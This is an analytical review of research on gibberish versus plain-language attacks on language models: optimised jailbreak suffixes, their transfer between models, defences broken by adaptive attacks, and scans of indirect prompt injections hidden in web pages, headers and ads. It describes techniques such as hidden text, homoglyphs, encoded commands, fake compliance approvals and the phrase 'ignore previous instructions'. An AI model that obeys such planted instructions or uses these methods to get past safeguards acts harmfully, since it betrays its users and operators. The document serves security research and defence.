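If the best attack is unnatural, a test restricted to natural inputs will make the system look safer than it is. In practice, though, a test uses the best attack its search finds, and a search with more freedom can get stuck and find a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues call it *hardness inversion* when a defence appears stronger against a more powerful attacker, and they treat it as a sign that the test was incomplete.

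Gilmer and colleagues also show how large the error can be, using a well-known defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. The defence assumes that an attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, and nobody had broken it under that rule despite many attempts. When they dropped the rule and altered the background as much as they liked, leaving the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

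Chen and colleagues found something similar in text when they tested another group's detector for suspicious word swaps. It caught 86% of the hateful tweets successfully altered by TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, but only 30% of those altered by ROCKET and 1.4% of those altered by the stronger version of DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Testing the detector only on fluent word swaps would have made it look far more effective than it was.

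The best-known evidence for language models comes from Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Two of the defences try to protect a model from instructions planted in the content it reads. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. A standard set of planted instructions succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but a search that adjusted its wording to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

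This supports the general principle but isn't evidence about gibberish. One of the successful inputs that Nasr and colleagues print is a readable notice that presents the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's request. The earlier tests had failed because they didn't adapt their attacks to the defence, a mistake a team could still make if it allowed every kind of gibberish.

### Whether attackers gain anything from gibberish

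The main objection is that gibberish may give an attacker nothing that plain language doesn't, even if attackers don't have to look natural, nobody checks the text, and restricted tests mislead. The most persuasive examples so far are altered pictures, misspelled insults and readable English. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks, which usually produce gibberish, "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods.

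Dropping the assumption that attacks must be imperceptible may also matter less once other unrealistic assumptions are dropped. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) agrees that real adversaries don't have to make their changes imperceptible, but notes that researchers tend to ignore two obstacles described earlier: the system around the model and the attacker's usual lack of access to the model's internals. Accounting for these obstacles makes attacks harder, which offsets some of the advantage attackers gain from being free to make visible changes.

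Answering the objection requires explaining why gibberish would work where ordinary language fails. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) say that training models to refuse harmful requests covers many examples of bad behaviour in natural language but little gibberish, partly because people can't write effective gibberish by hand. If they are right, a model may have learned to refuse a request in plain words without learning to refuse the same request followed by a meaningless string.

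For this claim, they cite a 2022 description of a typical training method, but they don't measure how much gibberish any developer's data contains. Their experiments test whether gibberish works, using a model they trained to write adversarial suffixes. They gave it 200 attempts at each request and counted a success only if two automated judges agreed that the reply was harmful. It succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% to GPT-4 and 18% to GPT-4o, all OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. AdvPrompter, an automated method that tries to keep its suffixes closer to normal language, succeeded on 4% of requests to GPT-4o. That is some evidence that gibberish has an advantage, though only over another automated method.

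Kumar and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. They failed to break the defence on any of their 100 test requests, and succeeded on only 10 of the 520 in the full collection. They list harmful requests rephrased in the past tense as another kind of input that safety training had missed. If safety training also misses grammatical requests, the gap isn't limited to gibberish.

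### Whether the gap has closed

Some developers of defences now train models to resist optimised text. Nasr and colleagues describe three defences, including circuit breakers, whose developers generated the training attacks partly by automatic search. But the team broke all three, along with nine other defences, so training on some optimised examples doesn't protect a model from the rest.

Larger models seem to resist standard suffix attacks better. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success falls as models grow. It also finds that scoring a reply by how it begins greatly overstates success compared with having GPT-4o judge the whole reply. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) did not test the 27-billion-parameter version of a model because attacks on the 12-billion version succeeded so rarely.

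Large models can still be vulnerable, though. *Claudini* (2026) reports optimised text that succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to resist planted instructions. The attackers had the model's weights and only had to make it print one fixed word. The best earlier automated methods, carefully tuned, had reached 82%. These studies used different models, goals and amounts of searching, so they don't contradict each other. A weak result from a standard attack may mean that the model is robust, or that nobody has searched hard enough for text that works.

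The Resurgence study also found that coding prompts were easier to attack than the usual harmful requests at every model size. It suggests that ordinary safety tests miss weaknesses in coding tasks. If so, a model's record of refusing dangerous questions may be a poor predictor of how it handles gibberish while writing software.

The weakness that Kumar and colleagues described still existed in 2026 in models whose weights an attacker can download. It is harder to exploit in other models, partly because strings found on one family of models largely fail on others, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports. Developers rarely publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much gibberish it contains.

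### The strongest attack and the likeliest one

Defenders of the argument can reply that they don't need to show that attackers prefer gibberish. Security researchers usually judge a defence by the strongest attack the threat model allows, because an attacker can study the defence and choose whatever beats it. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard to language models, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. They say a defence shouldn't count as secure merely because breaking it takes a cluster of ordinary graphics processors 24 hours.

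By this standard, a gibberish attack matters if it works. One of the 12 defences adds an automatically optimised instruction to the model's prompt to block harmful requests. The team's gradient-based attack beat this defence 96% of the time, and a second model that learned by trial and error to write attacks beat it 98% of the time. Although the gradient-based method is generally unreliable, it would have been enough on its own to show that this defence didn't work.

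Researchers can use the standard to test whether a defence works, but it doesn't help a company with a limited budget decide which weakness to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they want defenders to consider costs. A defender would first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's gain with the attack's cost. The defender would then combine that likelihood with the possible damage to get the risk, and weigh the risk against the price of a countermeasure.

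A defence can also cost something when nobody is attacking. Suppose it causes c extra errors per thousand ordinary inputs and prevents b errors per thousand inputs from attackers. If a share p of inputs come from attackers and all errors are equally bad, the defence is worth having only when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold implies that the defence lowers the error rate under attack by about 13 times as much as it raises the error rate otherwise. The defence would still be a bad choice for a service that receives one attack in a thousand inputs, unless a successful attack did much more damage than an ordinary mistake, as it easily might for an assistant that can send money or private files.

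*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this reasoning to software that detects network intrusions. It cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection, and argues that most defences against such attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit. This is partly because real intruders don't have the detector's internals, and the detector isn't built to answer their queries. An attacker targeting an email assistant built on an open model faces neither obstacle.

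Estimates of likelihood are also uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could say for sure how the phishing pages they examined were made. Gibberish text should be easier to recognise afterwards than a subtly altered logo, if someone keeps the inputs and looks at them.

Testing for gibberish attacks is easier to justify than a permanent defence. A company can run the test before release without inconveniencing users, whereas a perplexity filter that flags one ordinary request in ten affects them every day. The result also helps the company rank the threat, since without testing its assistant it can only guess how likely such an attack is to succeed.

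## Jailbreaking by the user

When a user tries to jailbreak a chat model, only the provider might object, through automatic filters on incoming messages or staff who review suspicious accounts. If neither reacts to gibberish, its oddness does not hinder the user.

A gibberish jailbreak may not gain the user anything. Jailbreaks matter mostly for models that run on other people's servers, where the user can't fine-tune the safety training away. Users of those models can already try role-play, persuasion and other tricks in ordinary language. Gibberish is worth using only if it works where those tricks fail or takes less effort.

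### One string for many requests

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, describe a common belief that optimised attacks are unrealistic because they often need many queries to the target and access to its internals. They don't give how the text looks as a reason. They add, without citing evidence, that providers therefore design commercial models to stop only weaker attacks written by people.

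Both obstacles are smaller if a user can find one string on an open model and add it, unchanged, to many different requests to a closed one. Researchers had generally assumed that finding such a string required searching over many requests and several models at once. Huang and colleagues tested this by searching for one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench (the later collection of that name), then trying every suffix with every request.

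Let J(i, j) be 1 if request i with suffix j draws a harmful reply, and 0 if it doesn't. They compared three success rates:

own-request rate = (1/50) × Σᵢ J(i, i)

average rate = (1/2500) × Σᵢ Σⱼ J(i, j)

best-suffix rate = the highest value, over all j, of (1/50) × Σᵢ J(i, j)

The best-suffix rate is by definition at least as high as the average rate. Surprisingly, the average rate was higher than the own-request rate, so a suffix made for some other request tended to work better than the one made for the request being tested. With the standard gibberish attack by Zou and colleagues, the own-request rate was 34% on Llama-2 and the best-suffix rate was 88%. On Llama-3, the rates were 2% and 18%.

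The search evidently falls well short of finding the best possible suffix for each request. If it had found them, no shared suffix could have done better. Huang and colleagues found that rerunning the search from different random starting points changed the results considerably, and that some requests produced stronger suffixes than others.

Fewer than one in ten of the suffixes worked broadly, so an attacker also has to identify those that do. In this experiment, the choice relied on the target's replies to all 2,500 combinations. An outsider who did the same with a commercial service would have to send it 2,500 harmful requests.

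### Gibberish against fluent text

Huang and colleagues then built a stronger attack, IRIS, which also tries to suppress the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusal. One version produces gibberish, while the other starts from a hand-written jailbreak and keeps the text fluent. They ran both searches on the small 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, picked the best suffix from each, and tried each suffix once on each of 50 new requests to other models. Two of those were open models hardened with circuit breakers, the defence that Kumar and colleagues had largely failed to break.

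| Target model | Standard gibberish attack | IRIS, gibberish | Standard fluent attack | IRIS, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | not reported | 74% | 34% | 46% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | not reported | 90% | 70% | 56% |

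The fluent version worked better on all four OpenAI models, and the gibberish version worked better on both hardened models. Each figure comes from a single string tried on 50 requests, so another string from the same search could give a noticeably different result.

On GPT-4o, IRIS added 20 points to each kind of attack. The fluent attack led by 54 points both with and without IRIS, so its advantage must come from something else, most likely the hand-written opening, which many models can follow because it is ordinary language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fluent version is only partly automatic because a person wrote this opening. The comparison is therefore between a string found entirely by a computer and a human-written jailbreak that a computer refined.

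The results on the hardened models are harder to explain. The hardened Llama-3 is a modified copy of the model used in the search, so it may have kept many of the quirks that the gibberish exploits. But the hardened Mistral comes from a different family, and the gibberish worked on it 90% of the time, the same rate as on the ordinary version in a slightly different test. The hardening may have done little against this kind of gibberish while giving some protection against fluent jailbreaks. That would fit Kumar and colleagues' view that safety training covers natural language better, though the experiment can't confirm it.

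The fluent version was clearly the better choice for a user who wanted harmful answers from GPT-4o. But a tester who tried only the fluent version on the hardened Llama-3 would have measured a 46% success rate and missed an attack that reached 74%.

### How safety training affects transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, are much more doubtful that such strings transfer. They tested 13 open models with 25 harmful requests, and measured how much adding a string raised the share of harmful replies compared with sending the request alone. Some models answer many harmful requests without any string, so the plain success rate would have counted those replies as successful attacks.

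How well a string transferred depended on how developers had made the target safe. Developers train some models to imitate example replies, including refusals. Others also go through preference optimisation, which pushes them towards replies that people or another model rated higher and away from those rated lower. Meade and colleagues searched for strings on the groups of models that had given Zou and colleagues their best results. On all six preference-trained targets (versions of Llama-2, Gemma and Starling), the average increase in harmful replies was close to zero. Several of the other models were vulnerable, but not all.

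Searching directly on a preference-trained model often failed too. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average increase was four percentage points after up to 24 hours of searching for each string. Strings found on either the 7-billion or the 13-billion version did not work on the other. Fluent strings from another automated attack also transferred poorly, so making the text readable would not have solved the problem.

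How often a model refused plain requests was a poor predictor of its resistance to optimised text. Meade and colleagues trained one model to imitate Llama-2's replies, and it learned to refuse as Llama-2 does but did not gain its resistance. On ordinary safety tests, the imitation gave slightly fewer harmful answers than one of the Starling models. Yet a short search for optimised text raised its rate of harmful replies by at least 40 points, while the same amount of searching had no effect on the Starling model.

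Preference training may not be the whole cause. A much smaller preference-trained model (1.3 billion parameters) was about as easy to attack as its imitation-trained counterpart. People had also tested several of the resistant models extensively by trying to break them. If the models' safety data contained as little gibberish as Kumar and colleagues suppose, their resistance to it must have come from a more general effect of training.

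*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The standard search succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 77% of requests to a Mistral model, a difference the paper attributes to Meta's safety training. But IRIS, with the same kind of access, produced gibberish that succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama-3, so the 5% figure partly reflects the weakness of the standard search.

### Why the two studies disagree

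Huang and colleagues call some suffixes "inherently universal and transferable", while Meade and colleagues conclude that such strings don't transfer consistently. Much of the disagreement arises because Huang and colleagues report the best result from 50 strings, while Meade and colleagues report the average of three.

Suppose a share g of the strings that a search produces transfer well. The chance that a batch of n strings contains at least one of them is

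1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If 5% of strings are good, a batch of three contains a good one only 14% of the time, while a batch of 50 contains one 92% of the time. Two teams could therefore run the same search on the same models and come away with opposite impressions. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single request on one small model, and finds that most work on at least a few other requests but that their strength varies widely.

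The choice of target models accounts for more of the gap. When Huang and colleagues used the standard attack, the best of 50 strings from another model succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Llama-2 and 2% of requests to Llama-3, but on at least 80% of requests to Vicuna. Meade and colleagues found the same pattern. They also repeated part of the original experiment by Zou and colleagues and got similar results on the older models, so they attribute their different conclusion to having tested a wider range of models.

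The two papers' results on the standard attack are therefore compatible, and Meade and colleagues explicitly don't claim that transferable strings are impossible. IRIS shows that a better search can find more of them, although its gibberish strings succeeded on only 8% of requests to Llama-2.

An attacker cares about the best string, provided they can identify it, because one good string can serve many requests and many users. The average across strings indicates how much work it takes to find a good one. Once a string circulates, the model's provider can block it. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions about closed models partly because providers might already have blocked such strings.

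### Many weak attempts

A user can also send many strings and hope that one works. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small model on 1,686 known suffixes to write new ones almost instantly. With 100 attempts per request, its suffixes drew harmful replies from two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 99% of requests and GPT-4o for 45%.

Individual suffixes rarely worked. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, a single attempt succeeded on 5% of requests, 25 attempts on 73% and 100 attempts on 96%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the formula above would predict 72% for 25 attempts and 99% for 100. Most of the high success rate thus comes from repetition. But repetition doesn't make every attack effective. When Huang and colleagues allowed 50 attempts per request with the standard gibberish attack, its success rate on GPT-4o stayed at 2%.

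The SALSA model wrote 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, so computation is no longer much of an obstacle once someone has trained such a model. The user still has to send the messages, however. A provider may well take one line of gibberish for a typing or pasting mistake, but if it looks at accounts as well as single messages, its monitoring system could easily detect 100 harmful requests from one account, each ending in different gibberish.

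The success rates may also overstate how often the user gets working instructions, since an automated judge can count a reply as harmful when it merely sounds compliant. Four researchers rated 40 replies that such a judge had counted as harmful, half obtained with SALSA and half with the earlier suffix generator by Kumar and colleagues. In this small sample, SALSA's replies averaged 4.62 out of 5 for relevance to the request, and the earlier generator's averaged 3.62. Many of the earlier generator's replies engaged only loosely with the request or gave little usable detail.

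### Gibberish with no request in it

In all these attacks, the harmful request stays in plain words and only the addition is strange. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the request. They searched for wholly meaningless inputs that would make a model begin a harmful answer, then checked whether it continued. Their search fixed only the opening words of the answer and left the rest to the model, whereas Cherepanova and Zou had made models reproduce whole sentences chosen in advance.

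| Model | Harmful openings that led to a full harmful reply | Average model evaluations per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

A language model judged the replies, and an attempt counted as a success only if the reply got full marks for both harmfulness and fitting the intended opening. The search was deliberately simple and used no gradients, but it needed the probabilities that the target model assigned to particular words, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

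Although their input contained no request, Rando and Vaiter had an easier task in some respects than Meade and colleagues, who reported near-failures on models of the same family as Llama 2. Meade and colleagues wanted one short string to work for 25 requests at once. Rando and Vaiter searched for a separate, much longer input for each target, and counted the best reply obtained at any point in the search. These differences make their rate for Llama 2 less surprising.

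Jailbreaking with gibberish alone was harder than an ordinary jailbreak. Rando and Vaiter point to earlier work in which a similar random search, combined with a well-designed written prompt, succeeded every time on the same set of requests with far fewer evaluations. Readable text evidently helps a normal jailbreak succeed by specifying what the answer should be about.

The researchers call the meaningless inputs "natural backdoors", meaning that training left them in the model without anyone planting them. They present the search as a diagnostic, not as a more realistic threat model or a more effective attack. A user has little reason to leave out the request when including it makes the search take less compute. The one plausible reason is to avoid a filter for harmful topics, but the inputs had far higher perplexity than normal text, and higher than suffix attacks, so a filter for strange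 text should catch them easily.

The result shows that a model can produce harmful content without being asked for it in any language. Training a model to recognise harmful requests might not prevent this. Rando and Vaiter suggest including gibberish inputs in safety training, and leave larger and better-defended models to future work.

### Models in use in 2026

Developers have since replaced the models attacked above, so those success rates don't describe current models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that the latest models have better defences against optimised suffixes, but that people can still jailbreak them over several turns of conversation. It gives no figures for the improvement. The nearest measurement is for planted instructions. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, gibberish found using a small open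 model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developers' own tests concentrate on other attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts written by language models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half of those prompts come from an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training. The second uses attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach based on the replies, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust frontier model to date on both tests, but reports no jailbreak test with optimised gibberish.

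OpenAI states that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers still got through 8.5% of the time, but the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that also check traffic in the released product. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, found no clear gain over recent models in a similar conversational test, and described the results as "directional rather than definitive".

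Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have done it with a prompt shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It had set the classifiers so cautiously that they also blocked some harmless requests.

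These results make jailbreaking a current commercial model look difficult by any method, but they are weak evidence on whether gibberish would work better or worse than plain language. An attacker model trained to write persuasive prompts may never produce the strings that a token-by-token search would find. Outside researchers can only test strings found on other models, and a poor result may only mean that the strings didn't transfer. The developer has the weights and could run the search on the model itself, which would be a much stronger test.

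## Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model reads them while working for a user. Unlike someone who jailbreaks a chat model, this user doesn't know about the attack or want it to work. Gibberish could therefore make the attack fail, but only if a person sees the text, suspects an attack and can stop it in time.

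### From the page to the agent

A site owner can put instructions for AI systems in text that a visitor's browser downloads but doesn't display, such as programmers' comments, descriptions written for search engines, and headers, which are lines of technical information that the server sends with the page. The page's style rules can also hide text in its body. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white-on-white text as an old trick for fooling search engines that has now turned up in a US court filing.

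An agent usually gets a web page through a tool that downloads it and extracts the text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested such tools on a fake council page about bin collections, which contained five hidden instructions to AI assistants and one visible one. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text, because the tools kept the words and ignored the style rules that hid some of them. The tools dropped the other two, which were in a programmer's comment and an image description. A visitor would see that a subscription cost £52, but the model also received an instruction to say it was free.

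The agent's user normally sees only the answer or the finished task. They might notice an error in the result, such as a paid service described as free, but a gibberish injection and a plain one can produce the same error. To see the planted text, they would have to inspect the page's source code, and many people use an agent so that they don't have to open the page.

If the company running the agent logs everything the agent reads, the log contains the planted text without the formatting that hid it. An engineer investigating a strange payment could easily find a plain command there. But a gibberish string might look like a decoding error, and the engineer might have to rerun the model with and without it to show that it caused the payment. By then the agent has already acted in either case, so the log mainly helps prevent later attacks.

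Text extraction can also easily break an optimised gibberish string, even if no person sees it, because extraction tools drop and reformat text. They usually leave an English sentence intact.

### Emails and code repositories

Site operators often plant hidden instructions on their own public pages, so they have no wish to remove them, and a visitor who notices one can do little except complain to the operator. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute 79.9% of the injections they found to the site's own operator and only 1.4% to comments and other posts by users.

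An email's recipient can delete a malicious message, but an assistant that sorts the inbox or drafts replies as messages arrive will process it first. The recipient might also open the message and see nothing odd, because a formatted email can hide text much as a web page can. Researchers have already planted working prompts in emails, developer resources and websites, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*.

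A code repository usually has maintainers who approve changes. They review the raw text, so they can see instructions that a web page would hide in white lettering or comments. Of these three settings, this is where a person is most likely to see planted text before an agent does.

But repositories contain many strings that look random, such as checksums, encryption keys, compressed code and test data. A maintainer would probably question an English sentence telling AI agents to run a command, but might scroll past a line of gibberish among similar lines. Review covers only proposed changes, so an agent that handles bug reports may read a stranger's text before any maintainer does. If the attacker owns the repository, review offers no protection.

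| Where the text is | Who might see it before the agent acts | Does hidden formatting help the attacker? | Can that person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Visitors and the site's operator | Yes | The operator can, but often wrote the text |
| Email | The recipient, if they open it first | Yes, in formatted messages | Yes, by deleting it |
| Proposed change to a code repository | Maintainers who review it | Very little | Yes, by rejecting it |
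| Bug report from a stranger | Maintainers, if they get to it first | Sometimes | Yes, by deleting it |

### What people plant on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. After manual review, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl pages contained an injection.

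About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display, and more than half of the total were in headers. The remaining 30% or so, 4,608 injections, were in the body of the page. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the injections were gone and 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the rest, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible.

The hidden group probably includes some text that people could read. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Mid-grey letters on white fall just below that ratio. The team also counted text outside the visible part of the page as hidden, though a visitor might reach some of it by scrolling.

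Text hidden from visitors may also fail to reach a model, because many tools discard headers and comments. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. She found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, nearly always to point them to another file. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as a prank. The injections were in plain, unconcealed language, which is unsurprising because browsers don't display headers.

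Andrews also tested three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found her test headers but did not act on them by default. When the user asked them to do whatever the site directed, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs.

The injections in the larger study were repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them by wording into 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. More than half of all the injections were plain-English requests for corrupted or meaningless output.

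Many of the people who wrote these injections were defending their own sites. About 4,100 injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's private instructions. Someone who wants to deter all crawlers has little reason to run a search that tailors a string to one model.

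The injections also lasted. The team looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. One would expect this if the site's owner wants the text there and visitors never see it.

### How often models obeyed

To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked each response by hand.

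| Form in which the model received the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The highest rate for any group of models was 8%, for small models given plain text. Extracting the plain text probably makes an injection more effective because it removes the signs that the text was hidden. The rates for source code and full responses were low partly because some pages were too long for the model to process, so they overstate how well models resisted.

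Commercial models with unpublished weights warned the user about the hidden injection in 25.1% of trials and followed it in 0.6%. In six cases, a model recognised the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to a summary task and to injections that people had left on websites, many as jokes. They don't measure how well a determined attacker could do with better English or with gibberish.

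### Signs of more serious attackers

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete a user's files. Google called these unsophisticated and did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

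Google reported that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals for the category, so the increase could amount to a small number of pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents' growing capabilities make them more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. The same templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools.

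Later reports support this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, catalogues 22 techniques that attackers had used on real web pages. Social engineering made up 85.2% of the methods for getting a model to comply. These attacks used plain language to claim special authority or to present the request as a security update, a test or a compliance task. Garbled text, in which odd punctuation and broken phrases partly obscure a command, made up 1.8%.

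Unit 42 classed 37.8% of the delivery methods as visible plain text, a much larger share than Khodayari and colleagues found. The two groups collected their cases differently, and Unit 42's list of delivery methods does not include headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found most of their invisible cases. Two of Unit 42's visible examples were in the page footer, which visitors tend to overlook, so an attacker can sometimes leave text in view and still expect nobody to read it.

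### The scam page and the advertisement reviewer

Unit 42's most elaborate example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The attacker needed shoppers to believe the advertisement and an automated reviewer to approve it, so they kept the visible page persuasive and added instructions to the reviewer that shoppers would not see.

The page contained 24 injection attempts, and the attacker had labelled the methods in the code. In some, the attacker told the reviewer that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement and that it should be approved. In others, the attacker repeated the command in several languages, replaced letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, or encoded the whole command so that it looked like random characters. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an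 advertisement reviewer in real use.

This attacker was willing to put text that makes no sense to people in the page's source code. But the encoded strings contained ordinary commands, and a model that knows a common encoding can decode them. The attacker did not need to search for a string that happened to affect one particular model. Encoding a command takes less work than that search when the goal is to get past a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, and it is more likely to work on a reviewer whose model the attacker can't identify.

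### What the choice of plain language suggests

Attackers don't need text to read naturally if they can hide it from people. For example, a shopper won't notice bad grammar in hidden instructions to the reviewer. This supports the researchers who think their field dismissed unnatural attacks too readily, because the demand for fluent text assumes that people will see it, and on most of these pages they don't. People's ability to notice unnatural text matters only on the remaining pages, where the text is visible.

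Attackers nevertheless wrote plain commands in places where they could have written anything, which supports the researchers who expect gibberish attacks to matter little. Plain commands were a practical choice because someone who writes a public page rarely knows which model will read it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that gibberish found on one family of models mostly fails on others. A plain command is easy to write and has some chance of working on any model that understands English.

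These reasons are weaker for an attacker with a single target. Someone who knows which open model a company's email assistant runs on can tailor a string to that model and send it only to that company. Even a perfect scan of the web would miss the string, because it might never appear on a public page.

### What the scans could not find

The scans would also have missed any page whose only injection was a string of meaningless tokens, because they started from phrases used in earlier attacks. Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from papers, news reports and demonstrations. They then swapped in alternative words to produce 3,963 phrases and searched for exact matches. Google and Forcepoint also started from popular phrases.

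Suppose the pages in a scan contain k injections of some kind, and the scan has a chance d of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − d)ᵏ

For pure gibberish, d is practically zero, so the scan would find no such injections whether the web contained none or 10,000. Finding none is therefore almost no evidence that they are rare.

Khodayari and colleagues considered measuring the perplexity of each page, which might have picked out gibberish, but decided this would take too much computation for more than a billion of them. It would also have given high scores to the product codes, tracking identifiers and fragments of software that fill web pages. If a perplexity check wrongly flagged one page in 10,000, the team would have had to review 120,000 extra pages, nearly four times the 31,206 matches they went through.

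A scan is more likely to find an injection that combines gibberish with a plain command, much as a jailbreak combines a gibberish suffix with a plain request. Even if a scan caught only one in five of these, it would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one in a group of 20. The scans are therefore some evidence that such mixtures were rare in late 2025, at least with commands that use familiar wording. They could miss a command such as "forward the latest invoice to this address", with or without gibberish attached, because it contains no stock phrase.

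The analysis after the search could also have hidden injections that combined readable instructions with gibberish. Before grouping the injections into templates, Khodayari and colleagues removed punctuation and replaced strings of letters and digits with placeholders, which might have erased much of a gibberish suffix. They would probably have noticed long runs of junk earlier, when they examined the text around the matches, but they were checking whether each match was a real instruction, not looking for optimised text. They describe their total as a lower bound and say they may have missed heavily disguised injections and those in other languages.

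Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether the passage belonged on the page. This step had a similar weakness, because gibberish has no apparent intent and could easily pass for a technical fault.

### Searching for hidden text instead

Searching for hidden text is a fairer test than searching for known phrases. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software picked out text that was tiny, nearly the same colour as the background, or almost invisible when displayed. A language model then classified each passage as attempted manipulation or an accident.

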